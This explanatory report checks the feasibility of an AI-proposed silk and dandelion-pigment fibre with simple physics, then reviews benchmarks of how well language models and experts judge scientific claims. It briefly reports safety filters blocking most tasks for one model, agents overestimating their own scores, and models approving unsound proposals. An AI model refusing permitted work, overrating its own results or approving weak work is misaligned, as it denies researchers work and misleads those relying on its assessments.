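A recalibrated range shows how far off a prediction could be, but not whether any value in the range is physically possible. Simple arithmetic can sometimes settle that in minutes. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks, because a figure that fails one needs no further work.

| Check | Effort | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
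| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units and orders of magnitude | Minutes | Wrong units; values wrong by powers of ten | Any value of a believable size |
| Conservation laws and theoretical limits | Minutes | More output than input; values above a physical ceiling | Everything below the ceiling, practical or not |
| Simple engineering model | About an hour | A mechanism too weak to produce the figure | Other mechanisms |
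| Best measured precedent | Hours or days | Nothing alone, but it can show that a value is attainable | Whether this design would attain it |
| Simulation | Days to months | A mechanism that fails even under ideal conditions | Whatever the simulation omits |

### Units, sizes and ceilings

The silk composite's predicted strength of 1.5 GPa has a suitable unit, since strength is force per area. The value is believable too. A filament 10 micrometres across would hold about 12 grams before breaking, a little more than the weight of two sheets of office paper.

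However, two numbers with the same unit can measure different quantities. Lepore, Bonaccorso and colleagues mention in *Silk reinforced with graphene or carbon nanotubes spun by spiders* that an earlier metal treatment raised spider silk to "1.5 GPa". That figure is a toughness, which can be given in GPa because energy per volume has the same unit as force per area.

The amount of material available sets some limits. In the proposal, the pigment could assemble into regular layers that reflect blue light at 450 nanometres. Such layers reflect most strongly at a wavelength of twice their spacing times the refractive index, which is about 1.55 for silk, so the pattern would have to repeat every 145 nanometres. If pigment makes up 1% of the volume, each pigment layer can be only about 1.5 nanometres thick, or a few molecules at most. Layers that thin reflect very little, so a bright colour would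 probably take hundreds of them, but a 10-micrometre filament has room for only about 70. A vivid blue fibre is therefore doubtful, though the calculation doesn't rule out a less vivid one.

Two predictions can also constrain each other. The proposal gives the composite a stiffness of 5 to 10 GPa, and stiffness is stress divided by stretch. To reach a stress of 1.5 GPa, a fibre that kept a stiffness of 10 GPa would have to stretch by 15%, and one that kept a stiffness of 5 GPa by 30%. Silks can stretch that far, but most soften as they stretch. *A study of the extraordinarily strong and tough silk produced by bagworms* (Yoshioka, Tsubota and colleagues, 2019) lists a spider dragline that starts with a stiffness of 10 GPa, stretches by 27% and breaks at 1.1 GPa, so the composite would have to soften less than that silk does.

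### Could the pigment carry the load?

The proposal attributes the extra strength partly to a "reinforcing effect" of the pigment. The simplest model of reinforcement is the rule of mixtures, which adds up the strengths of the ingredients in proportion to their volumes:

σ(composite) = V × σ(filler) + (1 − V) × σ(silk)

Here σ is strength and V is the filler's share of the volume. Rearranging the formula gives the strength that the filler would need:

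σ(filler) = [σ(composite) − (1 − V) × σ(silk)] / V

With 1% filler and silk at 1.0 GPa, this is (1.5 − 0.99) / 0.01, or 51 GPa. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the proposal's baseline range for silk. It also includes a row for 10% filler, which is well above the 0.1–1.0% of pigment by weight that the proposal specifies.

| Pigment, share of volume | Strength needed if silk breaks at 1.0 GPa | Strength needed if silk breaks at 0.5 GPa |
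| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 501 GPa | about 1,000 GPa |
| 1% | 51 GPa | about 100 GPa |
| 10% | 6 GPa | 10.5 GPa |

Few materials are nearly that strong. High-tensile steel breaks at about 1.5 GPa. *References for tensile strength of vitreous silica fibers at room temperature* (Gretarsson, 1999) gives about 9 GPa for the best fibres of pure silica glass. Lepore and colleagues used 45 GPa for carbon nanotubes and 130 GPa for graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in their own calculations. At 1% by volume, the pigment would have to be stronger than a carbon nanotube even on the more favourable baseline. At 0.1%, it would have to be almost four times as strong as graphene.

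The proposal names luteolin, a dandelion pigment. It is a small molecule, and only weak forces hold the molecules together in solid luteolin. As a rough rule, a flawless solid breaks at about a tenth of its stiffness. Crystals of small organic molecules typically have a stiffness of 10 to 20 GPa, so even a perfect one would break at 1 or 2 GPa, and real ones are much weaker. Adding 1% of a filler with a strength of 2 GPa to silk with a strength of 1.0 GPa gives a strength of 1.01 GPa.

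The proposal states the pigment content by weight, and the formula needs volume. The conversion is

V = (w/ρₚ) / [w/ρₚ + (1 − w)/ρₛ]

where w is the pigment's share of the weight and ρₚ and ρₛ are the densities of pigment and silk. Lepore and colleagues use 1.34 g/cm³ for silk. The proposal gives no density for the pigment, but most organic solids fall between 1.0 and 1.7 g/cm³, so 1% by weight is 0.8% to 1.3% by volume. The strength needed with silk at 1.0 GPa then lies between 38 and 64 GPa, which doesn't change the conclusion.

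Most of the model's other assumptions raise the pigment's predicted contribution to strength. The model assumes that the filler forms unbroken strands along the fibre, that these strands bond perfectly to the silk, and that both ingredients reach full strength at the same stretch. Scattered particles would carry less load. Lepore and colleagues also treat the rule as an upper bound.

The calculation assumes that the silk around the pigment is as strong as it was without it, but it could be stronger or weaker. The calculation therefore shows only that the pigment cannot carry the extra load. It does not rule out the composite reaching 1.5 GPa, but the silk itself would have to supply nearly all of the gain.

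The proposal does include ways to change the silk. The design principles that Ghafarollahi and Buehler list include aligning the silk's fibrils and linking its proteins with genipin, a plant-derived chemical. Both are reasonable to try, but the proposal doesn't connect a degree of alignment or a number of cross-links to a strength, so the derivation is still missing.

### Has any silk reached 1.5 GPa?

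A silk strength of 1.5 GPa is attainable if somebody has already measured it, whatever the proposal's reasons for the figure. One candidate measurement comes from Lepore and colleagues, who sprayed 15 cellar spiders with water containing carbon nanotubes or graphene and collected their silk. The strongest sample broke at 5.4 GPa.

The full results are less impressive. Silk strength rose in eight of the 15 spiders and fell in seven. Four spun silk stronger than 1.5 GPa before the treatment, and four did so after it. The average rose from 1.08 to 1.40 GPa, but the median fell slightly, from 0.65 to 0.61 GPa, so a few very high values account for the gain. The untreated silks ranged from 0.17 to 4.05 GPa, a very wide spread for one family of spiders. The experiment also had no control group that went through the same procedure without the carbon.

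Kelly, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanical and structural properties of major ampullate silk*, tried to repeat the result with 96 giant wood spiders and added control groups. They fed each spider by pipette, measured the thickness of single threads, and found no significant gain in strength and no carbon in the silk. They suspected a problem with the original strength measurements because Lepore and colleagues had tested bundles of 4 to 82 threads and calculated the area from an average thread, which can distort the strength. They also suspected that the carbon detected in the original study could have come from spray left in the boxes where the spiders spun.

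The rule of mixtures also gives a minimum nanotube content for the silk that reached 5.4 GPa. The same spider's untreated silk broke at 1.7 GPa, so with nanotubes at 45 GPa, the increase requires at least 8.5% nanotubes by volume. Lepore and colleagues estimated 15%. An amount that large should be easy to detect. Kelly and colleagues used a different species and feeding method, so they didn't disprove the original measurement, but that measurement is a poor precedent.

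Natural silks without any filler are better evidence. Yoshioka and colleagues measured an average strength of 2.0 GPa in 19 fibres from a Japanese bagworm, a caterpillar that hangs from branches in a case of silk and twigs. They credit an unusually regular structure that stays intact until the fibre breaks. In the same month, *The bagworm genome reveals a unique fibroin gene* (Kono, Nakamura and colleagues, 2019) reported only 0.64 GPa for the same species. A mistake about the fibres' thickness would change strength and stiffness by the same factor, but the two teams' strength measurements differ by a factor of three and their stiffness measurements by a factor of five, so the fibres or the testing must have differed in some other way.

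Another apparent precedent depends on how stress is defined. *Bioprospecting Finds the Toughest Biological Material* gives 1.85 GPa for web silk from Darwin's bark spider, but this is true stress, which divides the force by the fibre's cross-sectional area at the moment it breaks. A fibre thins as it stretches, so its true stress is higher than the more commonly used engineering stress, which divides by the original area. If the fibre keeps its volume as it stretches, the engineering value is about 1.3 GPa, below the silk proposal's figure.

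The proposal would probably use silkworm silk, and most attempts to strengthen it have stayed well below 1.5 GPa. In *Super-strong and Intrinsically Fluorescent Silkworm Silk from Carbon Nanodots Feeding*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2019) fed silkworms carbon particles a few nanometres wide. *Feeding Alginate-Coated Liquid Metal Nanodroplets to Silkworms for Highly Stretchable Silk Fibers* describes feeding them metal droplets. *Strong MXene induced conductive silk fibers* (2025) replaces the silk's natural gum with a coating that contains MXene, a conductive material made of very thin sheets. Renewable Carbon reports on silkworms with added genes for spider silk. *High-Performance Regenerated Silk Fibers as Building Blocks of Tissue Scaffolds* uses no filler, and its fibres are made from silk that the team dissolved, spun again and stretched in water.

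| Silk | Strength (GPa) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regenerated fibres, stretched wet | About 0.12 | *High-Performance Regenerated Silk Fibers as Building Blocks of Tissue Scaffolds* |
| Silkworms fed carbon nanodots | 0.52 (0.34 without) | Fan and colleagues |
| Silkworms fed liquid-metal droplets | Up to 0.81 | *Feeding Alginate-Coated Liquid Metal Nanodroplets to Silkworms for Highly Stretchable Silk Fibers* |
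| Silkworm silk with an MXene coating | 1.04 | *Strong MXene induced conductive silk fibers* |
| Spider silk from modified silkworms | 1.30 | Renewable Carbon |

The nanodot silk is the closest match to the proposal, because a small amount of additive gives it both colour and strength. It was 55% stronger than the control, a slightly larger relative gain than the 50% from 1.0 to 1.5 GPa, but the control was much weaker than 1.0 GPa. Fan and colleagues attribute the gain largely to changes in the silk. The share of crystalline material fell from 49% to 43%, and the protein chains in the regions between crystal and disorder became better aligned. The proposal would not lead one to expect these changes, because it credits the silk's strength to small protein crystals.

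Metal-treated spider silk is a similar case. Discover's *Metal Injections Make A Spider Silk that Spiderman Would Envy* reports that the outer metal coating contributed little to the strength. One of the researchers attributed the gain to metal inside the fibre, which displaced hydrogen bonds in the protein. An additive can therefore strengthen silk without carrying much load itself. The pigment might do the same, but results with carbon or metal are weak evidence about luteolin.

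The best precedent for silkworm silk with a strength of 1.5 GPa comes from a team at Tianjin University in China, which dissolved cocoons and spun the protein into new fibres. The university says these fibres are more than 70% stronger than average spider silk. The dragline strengths used to trace the baseline are 0.88 to 1.1 GPa, and 70% above that range is roughly 1.5 to 1.9 GPa.

The team drew the fibres through a bath of zinc and iron ions, and the metal could be what made them strong. When Rosen interviewed two outside silk scientists for *Science News*, they doubted this and gave more credit to how the team had removed the gum. Harsh boiling cuts silk proteins into short pieces, and longer proteins make stronger fibres. One of the gentler methods the team tried used a papaya enzyme at a lower temperature.

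*Effect of Strongly Alkaline Electrolyzed Water on Silk Degumming* also suggests that this step matters a lot. Single filaments cleaned with neutral soap held 58% more load than filaments treated with sodium carbonate. Load, unlike strength, is not adjusted for thickness, so differences in thickness may account for some of the gap.

For the silk proposal, this means that a re-spun silkworm fibre could probably reach 1.5 GPa, but the pigment isn't the reason to think so. The proposal's 50 °C limit on processing, meant mainly to save energy and protect the protein, may be its best-supported route to a stronger fibre. An experimenter who made the composite, measured 1.5 GPa and credited the dandelion pigment could easily be wrong. The planned pure-silk controls would reveal the mistake, provided they went through exactly the same processing.

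### What could a simulation add?

A simulation can test a mechanism that is too complicated for a one-line formula. The silk proposal includes a simulation of the motion of individual atoms for 100 to 500 nanoseconds, to find out where pigment molecules attach to silk proteins and how strongly. If they did not attach at all, the idea that pigment cross-links the silk would be doubtful. Attachment alone would not establish how pigment affects the strength of a fibre, which also depends on flaws far too large to simulate atom by atom. Stretching simulated silk by 20% in 500 nanoseconds would also be about 400 million times faster than the laboratory tests by Lepore and colleagues, and materials often seem stronger when pulled faster.

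Lepore and colleagues ran such a simulation themselves, with one silk protein surrounded by four nanotubes or four sheets of graphene. The carbon made the protein absorb more energy as it stretched, and they describe the agreement with their experiments as good. But graphene helped more than nanotubes in the simulation and less in the experiments. The simulation also assumed that the carbon was already touching the protein, so it could not have revealed the problem Kelly and colleagues later found, that no carbon seemed to enter the silk.

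Simulations are more dependable for showing the direction of an effect. *Progress in Multiscale Modeling of Silk Materials* reviews work in which more water-repelling segments in the protein made a fibre stronger but less stretchy. It also describes a simulation in which a strong electric field weakened silk, offered as a reason why electrospun fibres often disappoint. Simple arithmetic can test that explanation. The review gives the damaging field strength as about 0.1 volts per nanometre, while a typical electrospinning machine applies perhaps 20,000 volts across 20 centimetres, or 0.0001 volts per nanometre. The field is higher near the tip of the jet, but the thousandfold gap is a reason to doubt that this effect explains much in practice.

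A statistical model can sometimes replace a physical simulation. In *Generative modeling, design and analysis of spider silk protein sequences*, Lu, Kaplan and Buehler (2023) trained one on about 1,000 spider-silk proteins with measured fibre properties. The model generates a new protein sequence to match a set of target properties, then predicts the properties of the resulting silk. For five sets of targets, the best sequences scored between 0.56 and 0.89 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect. These scores compare the targets with the model's own predictions for silks that nobody had spun. The model's main input is the protein sequence, which a pigment leaves unchanged, so it would predict the same strength for silk with and without dandelion pigment.

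### The 30% energy saving

School physics is enough to start checking the proposal's other headline figure, the energy saving. According to the comparison table in Ghafarollahi and Buehler's paper, one could quantify the saving by comparing the energy used to boil silk with the energy used at low temperature.

Heating water takes energy in proportion to the rise in temperature. Going from 20 °C to 50 °C is a rise of 30 degrees, and going from 20 °C to 100 °C is a rise of 80. The cooler bath therefore needs 30/80 of the heat, a saving of 62.5%. This is a saving on heating water, while the proposal's 30% seems to refer to the whole process. If heating accounts for a share h of the old process's energy and nothing else changes, then

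0.625 × h = 0.30, so h = 0.48

The claim therefore requires heating to account for 48% of the energy used. That may well be true of a process based on boiling, so the figure passes this check.

But if the new steps use extra energy equal to a share x of the old total, the saving becomes 0.625h − x. With x at 10%, heating would have to be 64% of the old total to leave a 30% saving. If x is above 32.5%, a 30% saving is impossible even if the old process used all its energy to heat water.

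A cooler process could lose much of the energy it saves if it takes longer. A hot vat loses heat through its walls roughly in proportion to how much warmer it is than the room. In a 20 °C room, a vat at 50 °C loses heat at 30/80 of the rate of a boiling one, so after 80 minutes it has lost as much as the boiling vat loses in 30. Enzymes often work slowly, so this is a realistic concern. But an open boiling vat also loses a lot of energy as steam. The simple calculation leaves out this loss, and including it would favour the cooler process.

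To settle the figure, somebody would need the following data for both processes, per kilogram of finished fibre:

- the energy that goes into heating baths, minus any heat the factory recovers from used water
- the amount of water per kilogram of silk and the number of baths (Fan and colleagues boiled their cocoons three times, for 30 minutes each)
- how long each bath stays hot, and how much water boils away
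- the energy needed to make the enzymes and to extract the pigment from dandelions, including evaporating any solvent
- the energy used for drying, since evaporating a kilogram of water takes nearly seven times as much heat as bringing it from 20 °C to the boil
- whether the old process includes a hot dye bath that the pigment would make unnecessary

The dye bath could raise the saving above what the formula gives, and the enzymes and pigment extraction could cancel it. A silk factory's energy records should already contain most of the data for the old process, so a reader could check whether heating comes close to 48% before anyone runs an experiment.

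## How well do language models judge whether a claim is feasible?

The calculations on the silk composite needed little more than school physics, but somebody had to choose the right ones and look up the inputs. For a laboratory with hundreds of AI-written hypotheses, asking a language model whether each claim is feasible would be much quicker. Several teams have measured how often models get this right, mostly with claims from materials science.

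### Predicting what a paper will report

*MATTER-OF-FACT* (Jansen, Hassan and Wang, 2025) is the largest of these tests, built from 500 papers on superconductors, semiconductors, batteries and aerospace materials. A language model read each paper and wrote pairs of claims, one that the paper supported and one altered to make it false or infeasible. The most recent 4,400 of the roughly 8,400 claims form the test set. The system under test must label one claim at a time as feasible or infeasible, using only evidence from before the source paper appeared. Half of the claims are true, so guessing would score 50%.

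The best system, Claude Sonnet 3.7 (a model from early 2025) with 20 solved examples in its prompt, scored 72%. It scored 78% on qualitative claims, such as whether some effect helps a material stay superconducting, but 63% on quantitative ones, such as the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. The table also includes OpenAI's o4-mini and versions of both models that could search the literature or write and run a program.

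| System | All claims | Qualitative | Quantitative | True claims accepted | Altered claims rejected | Cost per 1,000 claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 with examples | 72% | 78% | 63% | 87% | 56% | $44 |
| Claude, plus literature search | 71% | 76% | 63% | 64% | 77% | $76 |
| Claude, plus code | 63% | 66% | 58% | 75% | 50% | $173 |
| o4-mini with examples | 71% | 76% | 63% | 71% | 70% | $15 |
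| o4-mini, plus literature search | 71% | 75% | 65% | 60% | 82% | $27 |
| o4-mini, plus code | 68% | 73% | 62% | 66% | 71% | $34 |

Every system did worse on quantitative claims. General knowledge is often enough to tell whether a treatment should help or harm, but spotting an altered number requires knowing roughly how large the effect is.

Searching the literature nearly doubled the cost without improving overall accuracy. It led both models to reject more altered claims, but also more true ones. Writing code made both models less accurate and quadrupled the cost for Claude. However, each program had only ten minutes to run and the model had no chance to fix its errors, so this was a weak test of what a simulation could add.

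When Jansen and colleagues gave the models the source paper, o4-mini scored 96% and Claude 100% (on part of the test set). These models could therefore understand the claims and check them against the text, but they had difficulty predicting the results without it. It isn't clear how well a person would predict them, because the materials scientist who checked the claims also had the source papers.

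### What a 72% score is worth

Accuracy on a balanced test is a poor guide to how useful a system would be as a filter, because far fewer than half of a model's hypotheses are likely to be true. Jansen and colleagues consider a case in which 1% are true, so 10,000 hypotheses would include 100 true ones and 9,900 false ones. The table applies the measured rates for two of the systems to this case.

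| Filter | True hypotheses kept | False hypotheses kept | Experiments per true hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 100 |
| Claude with examples (72% accurate) | 87 | 4,356 | 51 |
| o4-mini with literature search (71% accurate) | 60 | 1,782 | 31 |

The slightly less accurate system avoids far more experiments because it is better at rejecting false claims, though it also discards 40 of the 100 true hypotheses. Even so, 97% of the hypotheses that pass the filter are false. A filter like this can help a laboratory decide what to test first, but passing it is very weak evidence that a hypothesis is true.

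The calculation assumes that a model's false hypotheses are as easy to reject as altered claims from papers. The hypotheses could easily be harder to reject, because an altered claim often contradicts a result that earlier work made likely, while a new hypothesis may concern a combination that nobody has studied, such as silk and dandelion pigment.

An altered claim can also be false without being infeasible. Suppose a paper reports that a material becomes superconducting at 9 kelvin (K, degrees above absolute zero), and the altered claim says 12 K. The altered claim is false for the paper's sample, but another team might reach 12 K with a purer one. A model that answers "feasible" is marked wrong, even though 12 K may be achievable.

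Newer models have not done clearly better. *Experiments or Outcomes?* (Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro, 2026) tested five models on a sample of the claims, with a minimal prompt and no other evidence. GPT-5.1 scored 68%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 67% and Grok 4.1 Fast 65%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 70% on the full test set with a similarly simple prompt.

These models are out of date, and a high score from a current model would be hard to interpret. The papers date from 2022 to April 2025, so recent models' training data probably includes many of them. Jansen and colleagues checked for this in the models they tested by comparing each model's accuracy on claims from before and after its training cutoff, and found a difference of only about one percentage point. That is good evidence that those models weren't relying on memory, but it doesn't apply to later ones.

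### New claims rated by experts

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has a programme called SciFy (short for Scientific Feasibility) to develop software that judges scientific claims. According to Scientific American, the agency started it because unfounded claims about a rival's technology can lead the United States to pursue advances that aren't real.

For *SFBench*, Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026) recruited ten experts to write 197 new claims about batteries, aerospace alloys, superconductors and thin-film semiconductors. The experts rated each claim from −2 (95% confident it is infeasible) to +2 (95% confident it is feasible), with 0 meaning there is no strong argument either way.

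To compare two sets of ratings, Costello and colleagues use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

κ = 1 − [Σ (i − j)² × O(i, j)] / [Σ (i − j)² × E(i, j)]

O(i, j) is the share of claims that received rating i from one rater and j from the other. E(i, j) is the share expected by chance if each rater used each of the five levels as often as in the actual ratings, but without regard to the claim. The sums run over every pair of ratings. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A disagreement between +2 and −2 counts 16 times as much as one between +2 and +1.

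Agreement between the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.56 at first. When two experts gave ratings with opposite signs, the expert who wrote the claim revised the wording and sometimes the rating, and the other expert then rated it again. This raised kappa to 0.74. Since the ratings are spread roughly evenly over the five levels, chance would give an average squared difference of about 4. A kappa of 0.56 then corresponds to a typical difference of 1.3 steps on the scale, and 0.74 to about 1 step. Some of the improvement came from clearer wording, but some may have come from compromise.

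Costello and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 without web search. Each newer model's ratings agreed better with the experts' ratings, but none reached the experts' level of agreement with each other, which was 0.74. Each model's ratings were very similar across three runs, with a consistency of 0.81 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. This consistency is not evidence that the ratings are correct, just as getting the same figure from repeated requests is not evidence that the figure is correct.

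A precise number can matter little to whether a claim is feasible. One claim states that someone has made alloys of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum, with a crystal structure called A15, that are superconducting at temperatures up to 5.18 K. The expert rated it −2 and considered it highly improbable that superconductivity would survive in alloys with up to 80% magnetic elements. Iron, cobalt and nickel are magnetic, and magnetism tends to break up the electron pairs that carry current without resistance in ordinary superconductors.

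Checks on the number alone would not have caught this. The unit is right and the size is unremarkable, since some materials with the same crystal structure superconduct at close to 20 K. Rounding 5.18 to 5 wouldn't make the claim more feasible, because the expert objects to the ingredients. The figure may be a real measurement of a different alloy, since the experts based some of their claims on recent papers and then altered them.

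A rating of −2 is still an opinion, not a proof. The expert's explanation covers only conventional superconductors, and some iron compounds superconduct at tens of kelvin by a mechanism that physicists don't fully understand.

The experts found it much easier to write infeasible claims than feasible ones. For example, they could raise the share of one element until an alloy became brittle, then claim that someone had used the alloy for a part that has to bend. New feasible claims tended to be either obvious or impossible to agree on without an experiment. The silk composite's 1.5 GPa probably belongs in the second group. A test that selects for agreement will contain few such claims, so a model's SFBench score may overstate how well the model would judge them.

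### A tendency to approve

Models approve too many research proposals when they review each one as a whole. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 1,099 machine learning proposals was sound, meaning that the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. The proposals came from papers submitted to ICLR, a large conference, between 2022 and 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also one of the 12 models tested, extracted the hypothesis and plan from each paper and left out the results. The team labelled the proposals using the conference reviewers' soundness scores and excluded papers with middling scores or disagreement between reviewers.

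| Instruction to the model | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Strict: reject unless clearly strong | 36.2% | 19.9% |

These are averages over the 12 models. The strict instruction mostly replaced one kind of error with another, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal when given it. Claude Opus 4.6 performed best, approving 66% of the sound proposals and 28% of the unsound ones.

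With the standard instruction, a model's rejection is much more informative than its approval. Models rejected 26.0% of unsound proposals and 8.2% of sound ones, about a threefold difference, but they approved sound proposals only 1.2 times as often as unsound ones. It therefore makes sense to take a model's objections seriously and give little weight to its approval.

The reviewers had seen each paper's results, which may have influenced their scores. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. The published percentages imply that the researchers and reviewers agreed on about 80% of the 327, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. But when the team inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and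 experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

A hypothesis can come with a sound test plan even if its numbers have no basis. For example, the silk proposal's plan to test the composite against pure silk is equally reasonable whether the predicted strength is 1.5 GPa or 15 GPa.

A detailed plan may make a claim look more feasible than it is. Mohammadi and colleagues gave some models descriptions of a source paper's experiments without the results. On the *MATTER-OF-FACT* claims, this lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 67% to 53% and GPT-4o's from 60% to 55%. On a second set of statements, all supported by the literature, it raised Gemini's accuracy from 87% to 91% and GPT-4o's from 79% to 98%. The descriptions probably made these models answer "feasible" more often, whether or not the claim was true. GPT-5.1 did not show this effect. An AI-written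 hypothesis usually comes with a plan but no results, so it is safer to have a model judge the claim without the plan first.

Another weakness of scoring against a rubric is that a good average can hide a bad number. In *Hypothesis Generation for Materials Discovery and Design*, Kumbhar, Mishra and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called MatDesign from 50 papers, each reduced to a goal, a list of constraints and the published solution. Their system proposes 20 hypotheses for each goal, and OpenAI's o1-preview scores each one from 1 to 5 on six criteria: fit with the goal, scientific plausibility, novelty, testability, feasibility and scalability (scored together), and potential impact.

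The feasibility score covers cost, existing infrastructure and the effort of moving from laboratory to factory. None of these requires the judge to check an individual figure. The overall quality score is the plain average of the six criteria, so a hypothesis with full marks on five criteria and only 2 out of 5 for feasibility would score 27 out of 30, or 90%. The best version of the system scored 89%.

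Kumbhar and colleagues have a separate score that compares a hypothesis with the published solution, including the values of its properties. It can't be used on a new idea because there is no published solution to compare it with. Four doctoral students also rated 42 of the suggestions and ranked the versions of the system in the same order as o1-preview did. This agreement supports using the rubric to compare systems, but not to judge whether a particular strength or efficiency is attainable.

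### Forecasting the measurement

A feasible claim can still be wrong about what an experiment will find, so some researchers test whether models can predict the result. *SciPredict* has 405 questions based on experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Models without web search answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro is first with 25%, Claude Opus 4.5 has 23% and GPT-5.2 has 21%.

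The question format made a large difference to accuracy. Models generally did best on multiple-choice questions and worst when they had to supply a number, even though any value within a range set by experts counted as correct. Converting multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones also lowered accuracy, so part of a model's apparent skill comes from seeing the right answer among the options.

Human experts had one clear advantage over the models: they could tell when a prediction was possible. The experts rated how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated lowest and about 80% on those they rated highest. Models were right about 20% of the time however feasible they rated the question, but their accuracy rose with the experts' ratings. A laboratory could therefore ask a specialist which results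 are predictable and use a model's forecasts only for those.

Tests of forecasts should also compare them with a simple guess. *TasteVal* (2026) has models predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments, given the earlier experiments in each series and their scores. It compares their errors with those of two simple rules, repeating the last score and repeating the best score so far. Repeating the best score gives an error of 0.56 times the typical change between experiments, so a model with a larger error would add nothing. For the strength of a new pigmented silk fibre, the simple guess would be the measured strength of the same fibre without pigment.

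The most recent evidence is *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested models from late 2026 on 100 tasks from published experiments and 16 from unpublished ones. The models ran as agents with up to eight hours, a graphics processor and web access, but were not allowed to look up the results. Each agent ranked a set of candidates, such as ten electrolytes, by a measured property. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 is the correct order, 0 is the average for random orders and −1 is the exact reverse.

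On the published experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 0.48, but it completed only 44 of the 100 tasks because its safety filters blocked the others. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and scored 0.43 at its medium effort setting. Across all the models, a typical run put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The published tasks were deliberately difficult, and the team chose many of them partly by how GPT-6 Astra had done in trials. But scores were no higher on the unpublished experiments, which the team did not select in this way. Nearly every model beat random guessing on the unpublished experiments too, and the models could not have remembered those results because they had never been public.

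The models' accuracy depended heavily on the property. All of them ranked the electrolytes almost perfectly by ability to conduct ions, with scores of 0.89 to 0.95. When the models ranked many of the same liquids by the range of voltage each could withstand, the scores ran from −0.55 to 0.07. A model's good record on one property is therefore little reason to trust its predictions of another, even for the same material.

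Tu and colleagues also found that when candidates differed in a quantity such as concentration or temperature, the models tended to assume that the result would rise or fall steadily with it. A quarter of the models' rankings followed such a trend, compared with 11% of the rankings based on measurements. The team left the simplest trends out of the tasks, which makes this tendency look more harmful than it would be in general. It could still mislead someone who asks about an additive such as the pigment in the silk composite, because a little pigment might strengthen a fibre while more of it forms clumps where the fibre breaks.

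Neither raising the effort setting nor consulting a second model reliably improved the judgments. GPT-6 Astra took almost five times as long at its highest effort setting as at medium and scored no better. The models' rankings agreed more with each other (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33), so several models can easily share the same mistake. Averaging their rankings did beat the typical single ranking, but agreement between models should not count as confirmation. Agents overestimated their own scores by 0.20 on average, and their estimates were almost unrelated to their actual scores.

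### Asking about the silk composite

Asking a model whether "a composite of silk and dandelion pigment with a strength of 1.5 GPa" is feasible combines several questions. Asking them separately is better, because the measurements and calculations already described suggest different answers.

| Claim to put to the model | What the evidence suggests |
| --- | --- |
| A fibre spun from dissolved silkworm silk can reach 1.5 GPa | Probably feasible |
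| With 1% pigment, silk strengthens from 1.0 to 1.5 GPa because the pigment carries the extra load | Infeasible; the pigment would need a strength of about 51 GPa |
| With 1% pigment, silk strengthens from 1.0 to 1.5 GPa because the pigment changes the structure of the silk | Open |

A model that rates all three claims the same has probably responded to the general idea rather than to what each one states. The middle claim is a particularly useful test because a reader can check the answer with one line of arithmetic.

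Models are weakest on quantitative claims, so a user can also test whether the number affects the answer by asking the same question in new sessions with 0.6, 1.5 and 15 GPa. The ratings should differ, because ordinary silkworm silk reaches 0.6 GPa, while 15 GPa is well above the 9 GPa of the best silica glass fibres. If the model calls all three feasible, its approval of 1.5 GPa is not evidence that the value is feasible. If it accepts 0.6 and rejects 15, it can at least judge scale roughly, but telling 1.5 GPa from 1.1 requires much finer judgement.

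## How well do human experts judge AI-written ideas?

Language models tend to approve weak proposals, so a laboratory may prefer to have human specialists judge them. Most of the detailed evidence on how well specialists judge ideas comes from AI research, where testing an idea usually takes programming and computer time but no laboratory. This evidence covers their judgement of whole ideas, not of individual numbers.

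Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the best-known early test, with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Forty-nine of them each wrote an idea for a new way of prompting language models, and 79 reviewed ideas (24 did both). A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote every idea in one style, so that reviewers could not recognise the AI's ideas by their prose.

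| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas | AI ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 |

The difference in novelty was significant in all three of the team's statistical tests, but the difference in feasibility could easily be due to chance. The human ideas were not the experts' best. Most participants thought of theirs during the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas.

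Feasibility ratings barely correlated with the overall score (0.10), whereas novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85) correlated strongly with it. A high overall score is therefore very little evidence that the reviewer thought the project could be done. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) plots the same ratings and finds that more novel ideas tend to score lower on feasibility. The trade-off must be slight, though, because Si and colleagues report a correlation of only −0.07 between novelty and feasibility.

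The reviewers also often disagreed with each other. When the team used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with 56% of those choices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The same measure gives 66% to 72% for papers at large AI conferences, where reviewers can see results. The SFBench experts seem to have agreed more, but they rated single claims and could discuss the wording.

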